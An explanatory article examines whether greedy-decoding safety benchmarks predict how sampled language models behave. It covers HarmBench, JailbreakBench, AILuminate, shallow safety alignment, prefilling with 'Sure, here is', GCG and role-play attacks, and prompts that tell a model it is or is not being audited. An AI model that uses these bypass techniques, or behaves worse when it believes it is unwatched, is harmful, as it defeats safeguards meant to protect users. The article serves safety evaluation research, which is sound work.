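# Do deterministic safety benchmarks predict how a language model behaves when users sample from it?

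## How a model's answer is drawn and what a benchmark run fixes

A safety benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of test prompts, most of them requests the model should refuse, and a procedure for scoring the answers. Developers and buyers consult the scores when deciding whether to release or purchase a system. Many scores are based on a single answer per prompt, which testers often generate by having the software pick the most likely next word every time. Chat products usually draw each word at random from the model's probabilities instead, so one user may get a refusal while another who asks the same question gets a full answer. Researchers disagree about how well a score from most-likely-word answers predicts what those users will see, and much of the disagreement stems from simple arithmetic about how a model produces an answer.

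### From probabilities to an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Separate software, called the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the decoder picks a token that marks the end of the answer or the answer reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it.

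Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. However, two greedy runs of one model in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) gave identical text for only 63% of the prompts on one benchmark and 55% on another. Ordinary sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, with the settings that a product's users get. The most important settings are temperature and top-p.

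Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

q(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

Here p(x) is the model's probability for token x, q(x) is the probability the decoder uses, and the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the same rule in terms of the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Each score is divided by T, then exponentiated and rescaled. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and a temperature above 1 does the reverse. As T approaches 0, all the probability moves to the most likely token, which is why people call greedy decoding "temperature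 0" even though the formula would then divide by zero.

Top-p sampling comes from that same 2019 work, whose experiments also show why randomness is useful. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continue a story about unicorns by searching for a high-probability text, it kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Drawing from the full set of probabilities produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens add up to a sizeable chance of picking a bad one. To exclude those tokens, top-p sampling sorts all tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities sum to at least p, sets the other probabilities to zero, rescales, and draws. The set is smaller when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual default for p, contrasts "2 + 2 =",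 where the decoder keeps only "4", with "I enjoy eating", where it might keep fifty or more tokens.

### A prompt with two branches

Suppose a user sends a harmful request, and the model's first token begins a refusal with probability 0.70 and a compliant answer with probability 0.30. An answer that begins as a refusal is harmful 1% of the time, because the model occasionally apologises and then helps anyway. An answer that begins compliantly is harmful 95% of the time.

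At temperature 1 the chance of a harmful answer is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.292, or about 29%.

At temperature 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the decoder squares the two probabilities to get 0.49 and 0.09, then divides each by their sum, 0.58. This gives the refusal a probability of 0.845 and the compliant opening 0.155. If the harm rates within each branch stay at 1% and 95%, the overall chance of harm falls to about 16%. At temperature 2, it rises to about 38%. A real decoder would also apply the temperature to later tokens, which would shift the rates within each branch somewhat, but holding them fixed isolates the effect on the first token.

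A top-p of 0.7 has a more abrupt effect, because the refusal token reaches the threshold alone. The decoder discards the compliant opening, and the chance of harm drops to 1%. At a top-p of 0.9, the decoder needs both tokens to reach the threshold, so the chance of harm doesn't change. The order in which the decoder applies temperature and top-p can also matter. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) defines top-p on the model's original probabilities and applies the temperature to the remaining tokens. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, that order keeps both openings. Applying the temperature first would raise the refusal's probability to 0.845, and the decoder would drop the compliant opening.

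Greedy decoding takes the refusal token and then the most likely continuation, which will almost certainly be a refusal too. The tester records a safe answer and would get the same result by running the test again. The result would also be the same for a prompt on which the refusal had a probability of 0.999. The error can also go the other way. If the two opening probabilities were swapped, a greedy run would record a harmful answer, although about a third of sampled answers to that prompt would be harmless.

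An answer can turn toward compliance or refusal at many points, but its opening strongly affects the rest. In an experiment in *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe instructions, testers began the model's answer with "Sure, here is" and let it continue. Compliance rose from 22% to 76% of instructions for Llama-3-8b-instruct, but only from 18% to 37% for Gemma-7b-it, so some models can still refuse after a compliant opening. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Once sampling produced the first token of a supposedly forgotten answer, a token that greedy decoding kept passing over, the model assigned much higher probability to the rest of the answer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) makes use of the difference between greedy and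 sampled answers. It first checks whether the model's greedy answer opens as a refusal. If so, it returns that refusal; otherwise it samples at high temperature.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

The 29% in the example is the prompt's harm rate, the probability that one sampled answer to that prompt is harmful. This rate depends on the model and its settings.

The average harm rate is the mean of those rates over all the prompts in a set. A tester who samples one answer per prompt and takes the fraction that are harmful gets an unbiased estimate of it, though a noisy one if the set is small. A greedy run instead measures the fraction of prompts whose greedy answer is harmful. A hundred prompts like the one above would have an average harm rate of 29% and a greedy score at or near zero.

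The at-least-once rate is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a prompt is harmful. If the draws are independent and the prompt's harm rate is p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05 and k = 20, the chance that all twenty answers are safe is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the at-least-once rate is about 64%, compared with 5% for a single answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues generalise this quantity to the expected score of the worst of k answers, which lets a judge award partial marks. With yes-or-no marks, it reduces to the formula above.

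Two models can have the same average harm rate but very different at-least-once rates. Suppose one model always answers 5 of 100 prompts harmfully and never the other 95, while another has a 5% chance of answering each prompt harmfully. Both average 5%. Over twenty attempts at each prompt, the first model still gives harmful answers to only 5 prompts, while the second can be expected to answer about 64 harmfully at least once. A greedy run would give a harm rate of 5% for the first model and, most likely, close to zero for the second. The average is suited to measuring harm per answer in ordinary use, and the at-least-once rate is more relevant when an attacker can keep retrying.

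### A benchmark run, step by step

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark run similar to those in many later papers. It starts with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text and the rest involving images. An attack method, such as an automated search or a human-written template, turns each behaviour into one or more test prompts. The simplest method is to ask directly. The model being tested answers each prompt once, using greedy decoding, and a classifier marks the answer 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The attack success rate is the share of answers marked 1.

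*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) lists 100 harmful behaviours, pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic to catch models that refuse too much, and sets the temperature to zero for every model. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which describes an early version of the nonprofit's benchmark, reports a temperature of 0.01. This is practically the same as greedy decoding. In the two-branch example, it would give the compliant opening a chance below one in 10^36. The paper lists the low temperature as a limitation because a higher one might produce a larger share of unsafe answers.

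| Benchmark | Temperature | Top-p | Longest answer | Reason given for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues | 0 (greedy) | no effect | 512 tokens | efficiency |
| JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues | 0 (greedy) | no effect | 150 tokens | reproducibility |
| *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* | 0.01 | 0.7 | 500 tokens | less variation between answers |
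| *SORRY-Bench* | 0.7 for most models | 1.0 | 1,024 tokens | closeness to real use |

Studies still differ in how they draw a model's answers. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call greedy decoding the dominant set-up in research on whether models withstand attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses a temperature of 0 to "eliminate sampling variance", while *Suan* (2026) samples its safety tests at temperature 1.0 with top-p 0.9 and uses greedy decoding for tests of knowledge and reasoning. Most of this work takes a single answer per prompt. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, find this habit across language-model evaluation generally. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes it in safety benchmarks, where testers typically run each prompt once with a fixed temperature and a fixed random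 seed, the number that starts the random generator. Fixing the seed is meant to make a sampled answer repeatable, but it does not make that answer typical, since another seed might have produced a different one.

The prompts are fixed too, and most are short. Beyer and colleagues describe the common datasets as usually containing 100 to 500 single-turn English requests with a repetitive structure. MLCommons later built a much larger set for version 1.0 of its benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), whose official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of twelve hazard categories. A system's score is the percentage of its answers that break the benchmark's rules. Hired suppliers produced these 12,000 prompts, and none come from recorded conversations with real users, partly because of privacy.

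These scores also all depend on a judge, the classifier, model or person that decides whether an answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as harmful if the model carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to, so a program written to secretly record keystrokes counts even if the code does not work. This keeps a model from looking safe merely because it is incompetent. Judges vary a good deal in how accurately they apply a definition. Chao and colleagues compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. A rule that searches for set phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the best judge, the open model Llama-3-70B with a purpose-written prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time.

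In one example from *SORRY-Bench*, a model wrote a requested tweet calling climate change a hoax, then added a note disowning it. Human annotators counted this as compliance, but the automated judge counted it as a refusal. Judge errors matter a lot when violations are rare. AILuminate gives its top grade only to systems with at most 0.1% violating answers, or 12 in 12,000. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers would give a model with no violations a measured rate of 1%, ten times that limit. AILuminate's developers considered judge error the largest source of uncertainty in their results, ahead of sampling variation.

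### What changes in a product

The decoder is the most obvious difference. *SORRY-Bench* uses a temperature of 0.7 because commercial chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude sample by default. The interfaces that companies offer outside programmers also sample by default. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of how well models can attack other AI systems, lists a default temperature of 1.0 for most of the models it used, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.2 for some Gemini models. *SORRY-Bench* could not set the temperature for two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, because the interface did not allow it.

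A product also comes with a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the conversation. Benchmarks often leave it out, which can make a model look less safe than the product. In *SORRY-Bench*, Llama-3-8b-instruct complied with 22% of unsafe instructions with no system prompt, 9% with one that stressed safety, and 11% with one that asked only for helpfulness. MLCommons requires a company that adds a new system prompt to a tested system to present the resulting system as untested.

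Users send more than one message. *AILuminate* leaves out harms that emerge over a long dialogue or build up through repeated use, and Beyer and colleagues cite early evidence that models are less robust over several turns. Many products also give the model tools, such as web search or code execution. The model may then cause harm through its actions, which a judge that reads only the final text can miss.

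Filters, by contrast, reduce how often harmful answers reach users. A filter is a separate program that screens what goes into the model or comes out of it, and Mazeika and colleagues describe filtering as the most widely used defence in production. A filter that caught four in five harmful answers would cut the 29% in the two-branch example to about 6%. A benchmark run on the bare model doesn't measure this effect, and a run through a company's interface may include filters without the tester knowing.

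Suppose a company reports that its model gave no harmful answers in a greedy run. Some researchers would conclude little about the product from this, because the run doesn't test the other answers that sampling can produce. Others think a repeatable run is good enough for many purposes, such as comparing two versions of a model. A third group would worry less about the decoder than about the prompts, and would rather replay real conversations than change the temperature.

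## The case that greedy results misrepresent a deployed model

Critics of greedy scores argue that a greedy run measures a system few people use. Beyer and colleagues (2026) call the set-up unrealistic and say it makes models look safer than they are. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) objects more strongly. It responds to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that treats differing answers to the same prompt as a bug to fix, by arguing that "LLMs are not compilers". A compiler turns the same program into the same output every time, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers. On this view, a claim about a model's safety has to cover all of those answers.

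The argument is that products sample their answers, while a greedy run produces only one answer per prompt and so can miss harm that is quite likely. A product handles similar requests repeatedly, so even a modest harm rate will produce harmful answers. A developer who tunes a defence against greedy scores may also push harmful answers only just below the top choice.

### What users of current models get

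AWS's *Request and Response*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud service, lists a default temperature of 1 and a range of 0 to 1 for Claude models that accept the setting. Users therefore get the most random setting available unless a programmer lowers it. Programmers have less choice with newer models. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the model card for a system launched in June 2026, the temperature must stay at 1.0 and top-p at 0.99 or above, so the decoder can discard at most the least likely 1% of the probability at each step. Anthropic warns in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can reject a request that sets temperature or top-p. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other values.

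Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 because lower values may cause looping or worse results, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Holtzman and colleagues saw similar repetition in GPT-2. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* goes further and tells programmers to remove temperature and top-p from all requests. It advises those who want determinism to write explicit rules into the system prompt instead. Such rules may make answers more alike, but the decoder still samples them at random.

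The software developer Schmalbach writes in a blog post on Google's migration guide that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept these settings but ignore them. Google also now automatically redirects requests for the older Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A safety test written for the older model with a temperature of 0 could therefore run without error and record a different model's sampled answers as greedy ones.

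Testers still use greedy decoding where they can. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a safety study of 14 models, sets the temperature to 0 for every model that allows it. Such a comparison can mix greedy scores for some models with sampled scores for others.

These documents describe interfaces for programmers, and a company's own chat app may use different settings. Some deployments use greedy decoding. For example, a firm that extracts dates from contracts might set an older model's temperature to 0, and a greedy benchmark would then use the same decoding method as the firm. But the critics are right that users of the newest Claude and Gemini models get sampled answers.

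### One path among many answers

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that much safety testing assumes each prompt either produces harmful answers or does not. If that were true, one answer would be enough to classify each prompt. The two-branch prompt described earlier is a counterexample, because its greedy answer is a refusal but its harm rate is 29%.

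The harm rate can be much higher than that even when the greedy answer is a refusal. Greedy decoding compares individual tokens, and a compliant answer can begin in many ways. Suppose the refusal opening has a probability of 0.20 and ten different compliant openings have 0.08 each. Greedy decoding picks the refusal because it is the most likely single opening, but 80% of sampled answers begin compliantly. If the harm rates within the branches are again 1% and 95%, the prompt's harm rate is 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.95, or about 76%.

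Joshi and colleagues prove a general version of this point from the formula for the at-least-once rate. A tester who checks only the greedy answer and finds it safe reports no risk, but if the prompt's harm rate is 1%, sixteen sampled answers have about a 15% chance of including a harmful one. Joshi and colleagues are right that the greedy score can be "arbitrarily smaller" than the risk under sampling, because a safe greedy answer puts no useful limit on the total probability of the other answers.

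### Why the first few words matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. This could explain why a model that gives safe greedy answers can still be likely to give harmful ones when sampled. To show this effect of safety training, they compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the base models, which had not had safety training.

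The chat models worded their refusals very uniformly. On a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma's began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. This uniformity favors refusals in a greedy run, because it concentrates their probability on a few tokens, while compliant answers may spread theirs over many.

Qi and colleagues then began the base models' answers with the opening words of a refusal and let the models continue. Without these words, the Llama-2 base model answered 68.6% of the instructions harmfully. The rate fell to 14.4% when the answer began with "I apologize", and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the longer opening cut the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining seldom go on to comply. Safety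 training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect just by making a model likely to open with a refusal.

To find out where training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues took a set of harmful answers and compared the chat and base models' next-token probabilities at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

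D = Σ a(x) log(a(x) / b(x))

Here a(x) is the chat model's probability for token x, b(x) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. D was much larger at the first few positions than at later ones, so a chat model already partway into a harmful answer continues it much as the base model would. When Qi and colleagues gave the chat models longer openings of harmful answers to continue, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over half.

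They trace this pattern to how the models learn. In the first stage of safety training, a model imitates answers written by people, who don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In a later stage, the model generates its own answers and gets a reward or penalty for each. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, the training has little chance to penalise what would follow a harmful opening.

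If a refusal is the most likely opening, greedy decoding always produces it. Sampling sometimes draws a different first token, and little of the safety training applies after that. Qi and colleagues say this is why random sampling alone can make safety-trained models produce harmful answers.

Llama-2 and Gemma-7B are old models, and later work suggests that the weakness depends on the training method. Qi and colleagues themselves made a model more robust to sampling by training it on examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that changing the order of the training examples suppressed unsafe tokens much further into an answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 under standard training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal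 signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on, but these signs appear mainly when researchers insert special marker tokens into the text, and much less in the answer's own tokens.

Deeper training would narrow the gap between greedy and sampled results. If it cut the harm rate after a compliant opening from 95% to 30%, the two-branch prompt's harm rate would fall from 29% to about 10%, while its greedy answer would stay the same. Many newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 by default, generate a long stretch of sampled reasoning before the first visible word of their answer, so the findings on Llama-2 may not fully apply to them.

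### Small rates in a large product

A prompt with a harm rate of 1% looks fairly safe to one person who asks once. If a hundred people ask, the chance that at least one gets a harmful answer is 63%. With a thousand people it exceeds 99.99%, and a million requests would yield about 10,000 harmful answers. Someone relying on a greedy run that returned a refusal for this prompt would expect none.

A single user can also get several answers by pressing "regenerate". Repeated attempts raise the success rate of deliberate misuse too, which is one reason Beyer and colleagues want testers to report clearly whether a result comes from one attempt or many.

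The company running the product is nearly certain to see some harm, while someone who asks once still faces a 1% risk. That near-certainty doesn't depend on sampling, since a product that used greedy decoding and answered 1% of its requests harmfully would also produce 10,000 harmful answers per million. An error in the estimated rate matters more when a product has many users, but we can't tell from the number of users whether the greedy estimate is too low.

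### Defences tuned to the top answer

Suppose that, for some request, a model has a 45% chance of starting with a refusal and a 55% chance of starting to comply. The greedy answer is harmful, and the harm rate under sampling is about 53%, using the same branch rates as before. A developer then adds a defence that swaps the two probabilities. The greedy answer becomes a refusal, so a benchmark of such prompts would show harmful answers falling from 100% to zero, while the harm rate under sampling falls only to 43%.

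A developer who chooses defences by greedy score cannot tell this defence from one that lowers the harm rate to 1%. Beyer and colleagues cite Scholten and colleagues, whose work includes unlearning, as evidence that models that look robust in greedy runs can still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time when sampled.

Joshi and colleagues see a precedent in GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark from 2018 that allowed one answer per question and gave each model a single overall score. Within about two years, models matched or passed the estimated human score, but later studies found that many of these models relied on shortcuts and did much worse on reworded questions. Joshi and colleagues expect a similar result if developers optimise for one fixed answer per prompt. The comparison is suggestive, but GLUE's problems came largely from flaws in its questions, which sampling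 more answers would not have fixed.

### One greedy answer against eight sampled ones

*Stochastic CHAOS* also describes an experiment that directly compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, with a top-p of 0.9, and with batches of 8, 16 or 32 sampled answers. A batch fails if any answer in it is harmful. The prompts come from collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, along with versions that recast the requests as stories or role-play. Some versions include a statement that a safety team will audit the model's answer, and others a statement that nobody will see it.

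The first two columns of figures below are the paper's results for seven open models. The last column, calculated from the second, gives the lowest average harm rate per answer that could produce the batch result. This is the rate if every prompt were equally risky and the draws were independent.

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of 8 sampled answers harmful | Lowest average harm rate that fits |
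|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | 52% | 70% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 9.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19% | 45% | 7.2% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 13% | 40% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 4.0% |

In the most striking result, DeepSeek-R1-Distill's greedy answers were harmful on 3% of the prompts, and at least one of eight sampled answers was harmful on another 25%. A greedy run would therefore have missed about nine in ten of the risky prompts. Joshi and colleagues also examine a single prompt whose greedy answer was safe. Three of the sixteen answers they collected for it were harmful, which suggests a harm rate of about 19%. At that rate, sixteen sampled answers would include a harmful one about 96% of the time. The researchers chose this prompt as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such prompts are.

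It is doubtful that these numbers are measurements, so the table is safer to read as an illustration of the argument than as evidence for it. In the table's caption, the main pattern is said to appear "in our simulations", and the caption to a similar table on reasoning tasks refers to "simulated values". The paper also describes its prompts and models as though the researchers had run them, and doesn't make clear which figures came from real answers. The figures also seem inconsistent. According to one caption, many models reach 10–30% after 16 or 32 answers, but six of the seven models in the table are already above 30% after eight.

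Even if the numbers are real, the comparison changes both the decoder and the number of answers. As the last column shows, Llama-3.1-8B's 32% could come from an average harm rate per answer as low as 4.7%, which is below its greedy score of 6%, or as high as 32%, if the same prompts failed every time. A sampled answer could therefore be much more likely to be harmful than a greedy one, or slightly less likely. A fairer test would also report the harm rate of single sampled answers.

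Judge errors also build up when a test counts the worst of many answers, as Beyer and colleagues warn. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, and its errors were independent, it would mark 7.7% of prompts as harmful after eight answers, even if all eight were safe. An error rate of about 4.2% on both greedy and sampled answers would create a gap of 25 percentage points between the greedy and eight-sample results, even if every answer were safe.

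Joshi and colleagues also claim that greedy decoding misses more of the risk in more capable models. In their table, the share of risky prompts it misses rises from 20% for Phi-2 to 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. But the at-least-once rate falls from 75% to 28% over the same models, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill is the safest of the seven under sampling. Among the five models with the lowest greedy scores, the gap between the at-least-once rate and the greedy score stays at 25 to 27 points. The missed share grows mainly because fewer failures appear under greedy decoding.

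### How often, and by how much

The argument shows that a greedy run can miss substantial harm, but how often this happens depends on how harm rates vary between prompts. Greedy scores would predict behaviour very well for a model like the one in the earlier comparison that always answers 5 of 100 prompts harmfully and never the other 95, but very poorly for a model with a 29% harm rate on every prompt. Neither the proof nor the worked examples show whether real models are more like the first or the second.

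Greedy results can also overstate harm. Beyer and colleagues note that a prompt that gets a harmful answer in a greedy run may not do so reliably when the model samples. If a benchmark overstates harm on some prompts and understates it on others, the errors may partly cancel in the average, even though individual prompts are badly misjudged.

Beyer and colleagues rely mostly on earlier papers for their claim that greedy results are over-optimistic. Their own experiments concern other sources of error. In one, small and reasonable differences in how testers set up the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B moved its success rate between 71% and 85%. In another, covering more than five million answers, two widely used judges differed by up to 24 percentage points on the same model. A tester who switched to realistic sampling but kept a poor judge could still get the wrong answer.

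Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per prompt under realistic conditions and judging each one separately. They also point out, citing Miller, that resampling can't reduce noise under greedy decoding. Joshi and colleagues want results for 4, 8 and 16 answers per prompt, with the decoder named as part of the test. They would still keep deterministic runs for some jobs, such as checking whether a software update has changed a model's behaviour or replaying an incident exactly.

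## The case for deterministic test runs

Benchmark authors who choose greedy decoding mostly want scores that other people can check and compare. They seldom argue that it matches what users get. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, first compared 13 models on existing benchmarks. On the fixed-prompt benchmarks, it took one deterministic answer per prompt and listed this choice under "reproducibility settings". *Suan* gives a similar reason, "objective and reproducible outputs", for using greedy decoding in its capability tests, but it uses sampling in its safety tests.

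### What a fixed decoder offers

Greedy decoding removes the noise from sampling answers at random. Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts and a model answers each one harmfully 10% of the time. With one sampled answer per prompt, the score has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so two runs of the same model would differ by more than two points about a third of the time. If greedy runs were perfectly repeatable, any change in the score would come from the model or the test set-up.

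*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), a Bengali benchmark of 18 models from nine vendors, uses a temperature of 0 to separate "the model's policy decision from sampling noise". It cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that decoding settings alone can move open models' safety rates from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts. That is a good reason to test every model with the same settings, but also a reason to doubt that a score from one setting applies to a product that uses another. A temperature of 0 also can't isolate a single decision when a model refuses 70% of the time and complies the rest.

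Greedy decoding doesn't remove other sources of noise, such as which prompts happen to be in the test, and repeating a greedy run doesn't reduce the uncertainty from that choice of prompts. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 prompts produce harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for new prompts of the same kind runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

The other main attraction of deterministic runs is that they save time and money, because each prompt needs only one answer. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) reports that few benchmark studies measure the uncertainty in their scores, partly because repeating experiments takes time and money. Twenty answers to each of AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would mean generating and judging 240,000 answers. The saving is proportionally much smaller when a test includes an automated attack that requires a lot of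 computation. Beyer and colleagues count 256,000 passes through the model per prompt for GCG, a widely used attack that searches for text to add to a request. A 500-token answer takes 500 passes, so nineteen extra answers would add less than 4% to the attack's passes, not counting the work of judging them.

However, the cost argument supports taking one answer per prompt, and that answer can be sampled. A sampled answer costs the same as a greedy one and gives an unbiased, though noisier, estimate of the average harm rate.

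Official guidance doesn't settle whether test runs should be deterministic. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, advises testers to weigh comparability, resemblance to real use and cost, to justify their temperature and top-p, and to run several trials per test item. But the guidance is mainly about capability tests and excludes refusal testing.

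### Errors in both directions

A greedy answer can also be harmful when most sampled answers are refusals, so errors in the two directions can cancel out. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, ten have a harm rate of 30%, another ten have a harm rate of 70%, and the rest are always safe. If each greedy answer matches the majority of sampled answers, the greedy score is 10%, the same as the average harm rate, even though the greedy answers give the wrong harm rate for twenty prompts.

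The errors cancel only if the prompts with harm rates below one half balance those above it, which seems unlikely for a well-trained model. If twenty prompts in a hundred had a harm rate of 30%, five had 70% and the rest had zero, the greedy score would be 5% and the average harm rate 9.5%. Safety training is meant to lower harm rates, so it should leave more prompts below one half than above it. The uniform openings that Qi and colleagues found also favour refusals in greedy decoding.

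Deterministic tests are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating their average harm rates. A test that understated every model's harm by half would still rank the models correctly, and unlearning methods have kept their ranking under sampling. But the ranking can be wrong when models' harmful responses are distributed differently across prompts, as with the two models described earlier that have the same average harm rate but very different greedy scores.

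### Evidence from capability tests

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with sampling on seven capability benchmarks, using a temperature and top-p of 1.0 and between 16 and 128 sampled runs. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on six of these benchmarks. The last column covers all the models they ranked and shows the share of model pairs that the greedy and sampling rankings put in the same order. Without ties, this share is (1 + τ)/2, where Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

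| Benchmark | Greedy score | Average sampled score | Gap between best and worst sampled run | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 26.8 | 29.2 | 2.8 | 96% |
| Arena-Hard (harder, often technical requests) | 23.5 | 18.4 | 2.7 | 94% |
| MixEval (short factual answers) | 74.6 | 72.5 | 0.9 | 89% |
| MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 47.8 | 50.7 | 2.8 | 94% |
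| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.6 | 64.4 | 13.4 | 86% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 31.8 | 18.3 | 89% |

Greedy decoding gave higher scores than sampling for most models and tasks, with AlpacaEval the main exception. Most pairs of models ranked in the same order under both methods, but models with close scores could swap places. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B beat Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 under greedy decoding but lost 16.1 to 18.4 under sampling.

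The ranking result supports using greedy tests to compare models. The higher greedy scores are a problem when the tests are used to predict behaviour, because they can greatly overstate how well a model performs when sampled. One model scored 58.5 on HumanEval with greedy decoding, but only 31.8% of its sampled programs worked. If refusing a harmful request is like getting a question right, the same bias would make models look safer than they are. The gap may well be smaller for refusals, since a refusal can survive many changes of wording while one badly chosen token can break a program, but none of the seven benchmarks tests this.

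Song and colleagues also found that further alignment training, which teaches a model from people's preferences between answers, reduced the variation between sampled runs on four of the six benchmarks in the table. This suggests that such training makes models more consistent, which should help greedy tests. But it is weak evidence about rare harm, because a model could have very stable scores and still give a harmful answer once in every hundred requests. A prompt with a harm rate of p contributes p(1 − p) to the variance in the number of harmful answers, which is 0.25 when p is 50% and only about 0.01 when p is 1%.

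*Beyond the Singular* (2025), which also studied capability tests, concludes that even a modest number of sampled answers estimates a model's chance of answering correctly better than a greedy answer does. This is unsurprising, because that chance is defined by sampling, but it is also what someone using a product that samples its answers would want to know.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different answers

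On ordinary servers, greedy decoding often gives different answers on a second run, even though the case for it depends on getting the same ones. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

The problem starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of significant digits, and round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding 8 to 1,000 gives 1,010. The order of the additions therefore affects the result, and a model computes its token probabilities from many long sums.

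The order of the additions can change because a server processes several users' requests in a batch. With a large batch, each core of the graphics chip can add up all the numbers for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and then combine the subtotals. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet.

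The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results every time. It disputes the explanation, held by many engineers, that answers vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server would repeat its answers exactly if it received the same batches of requests, but a user can't control what other people send.

The differences are usually far too small to change an answer, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a recipe continues with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 or "butter" at 0.499. A tiny shift reverses the order, so greedy decoding picks "butter" and the rest of the answer follows from it. The size of the differences also depends on the number format. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Sindiramutty (2026) measured differences eight times larger in bfloat16,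 a common 16-bit format, than in float16, and 8,192 times larger in float16 than in 32-bit numbers.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and later near-ties between possible next tokens split the responses further.

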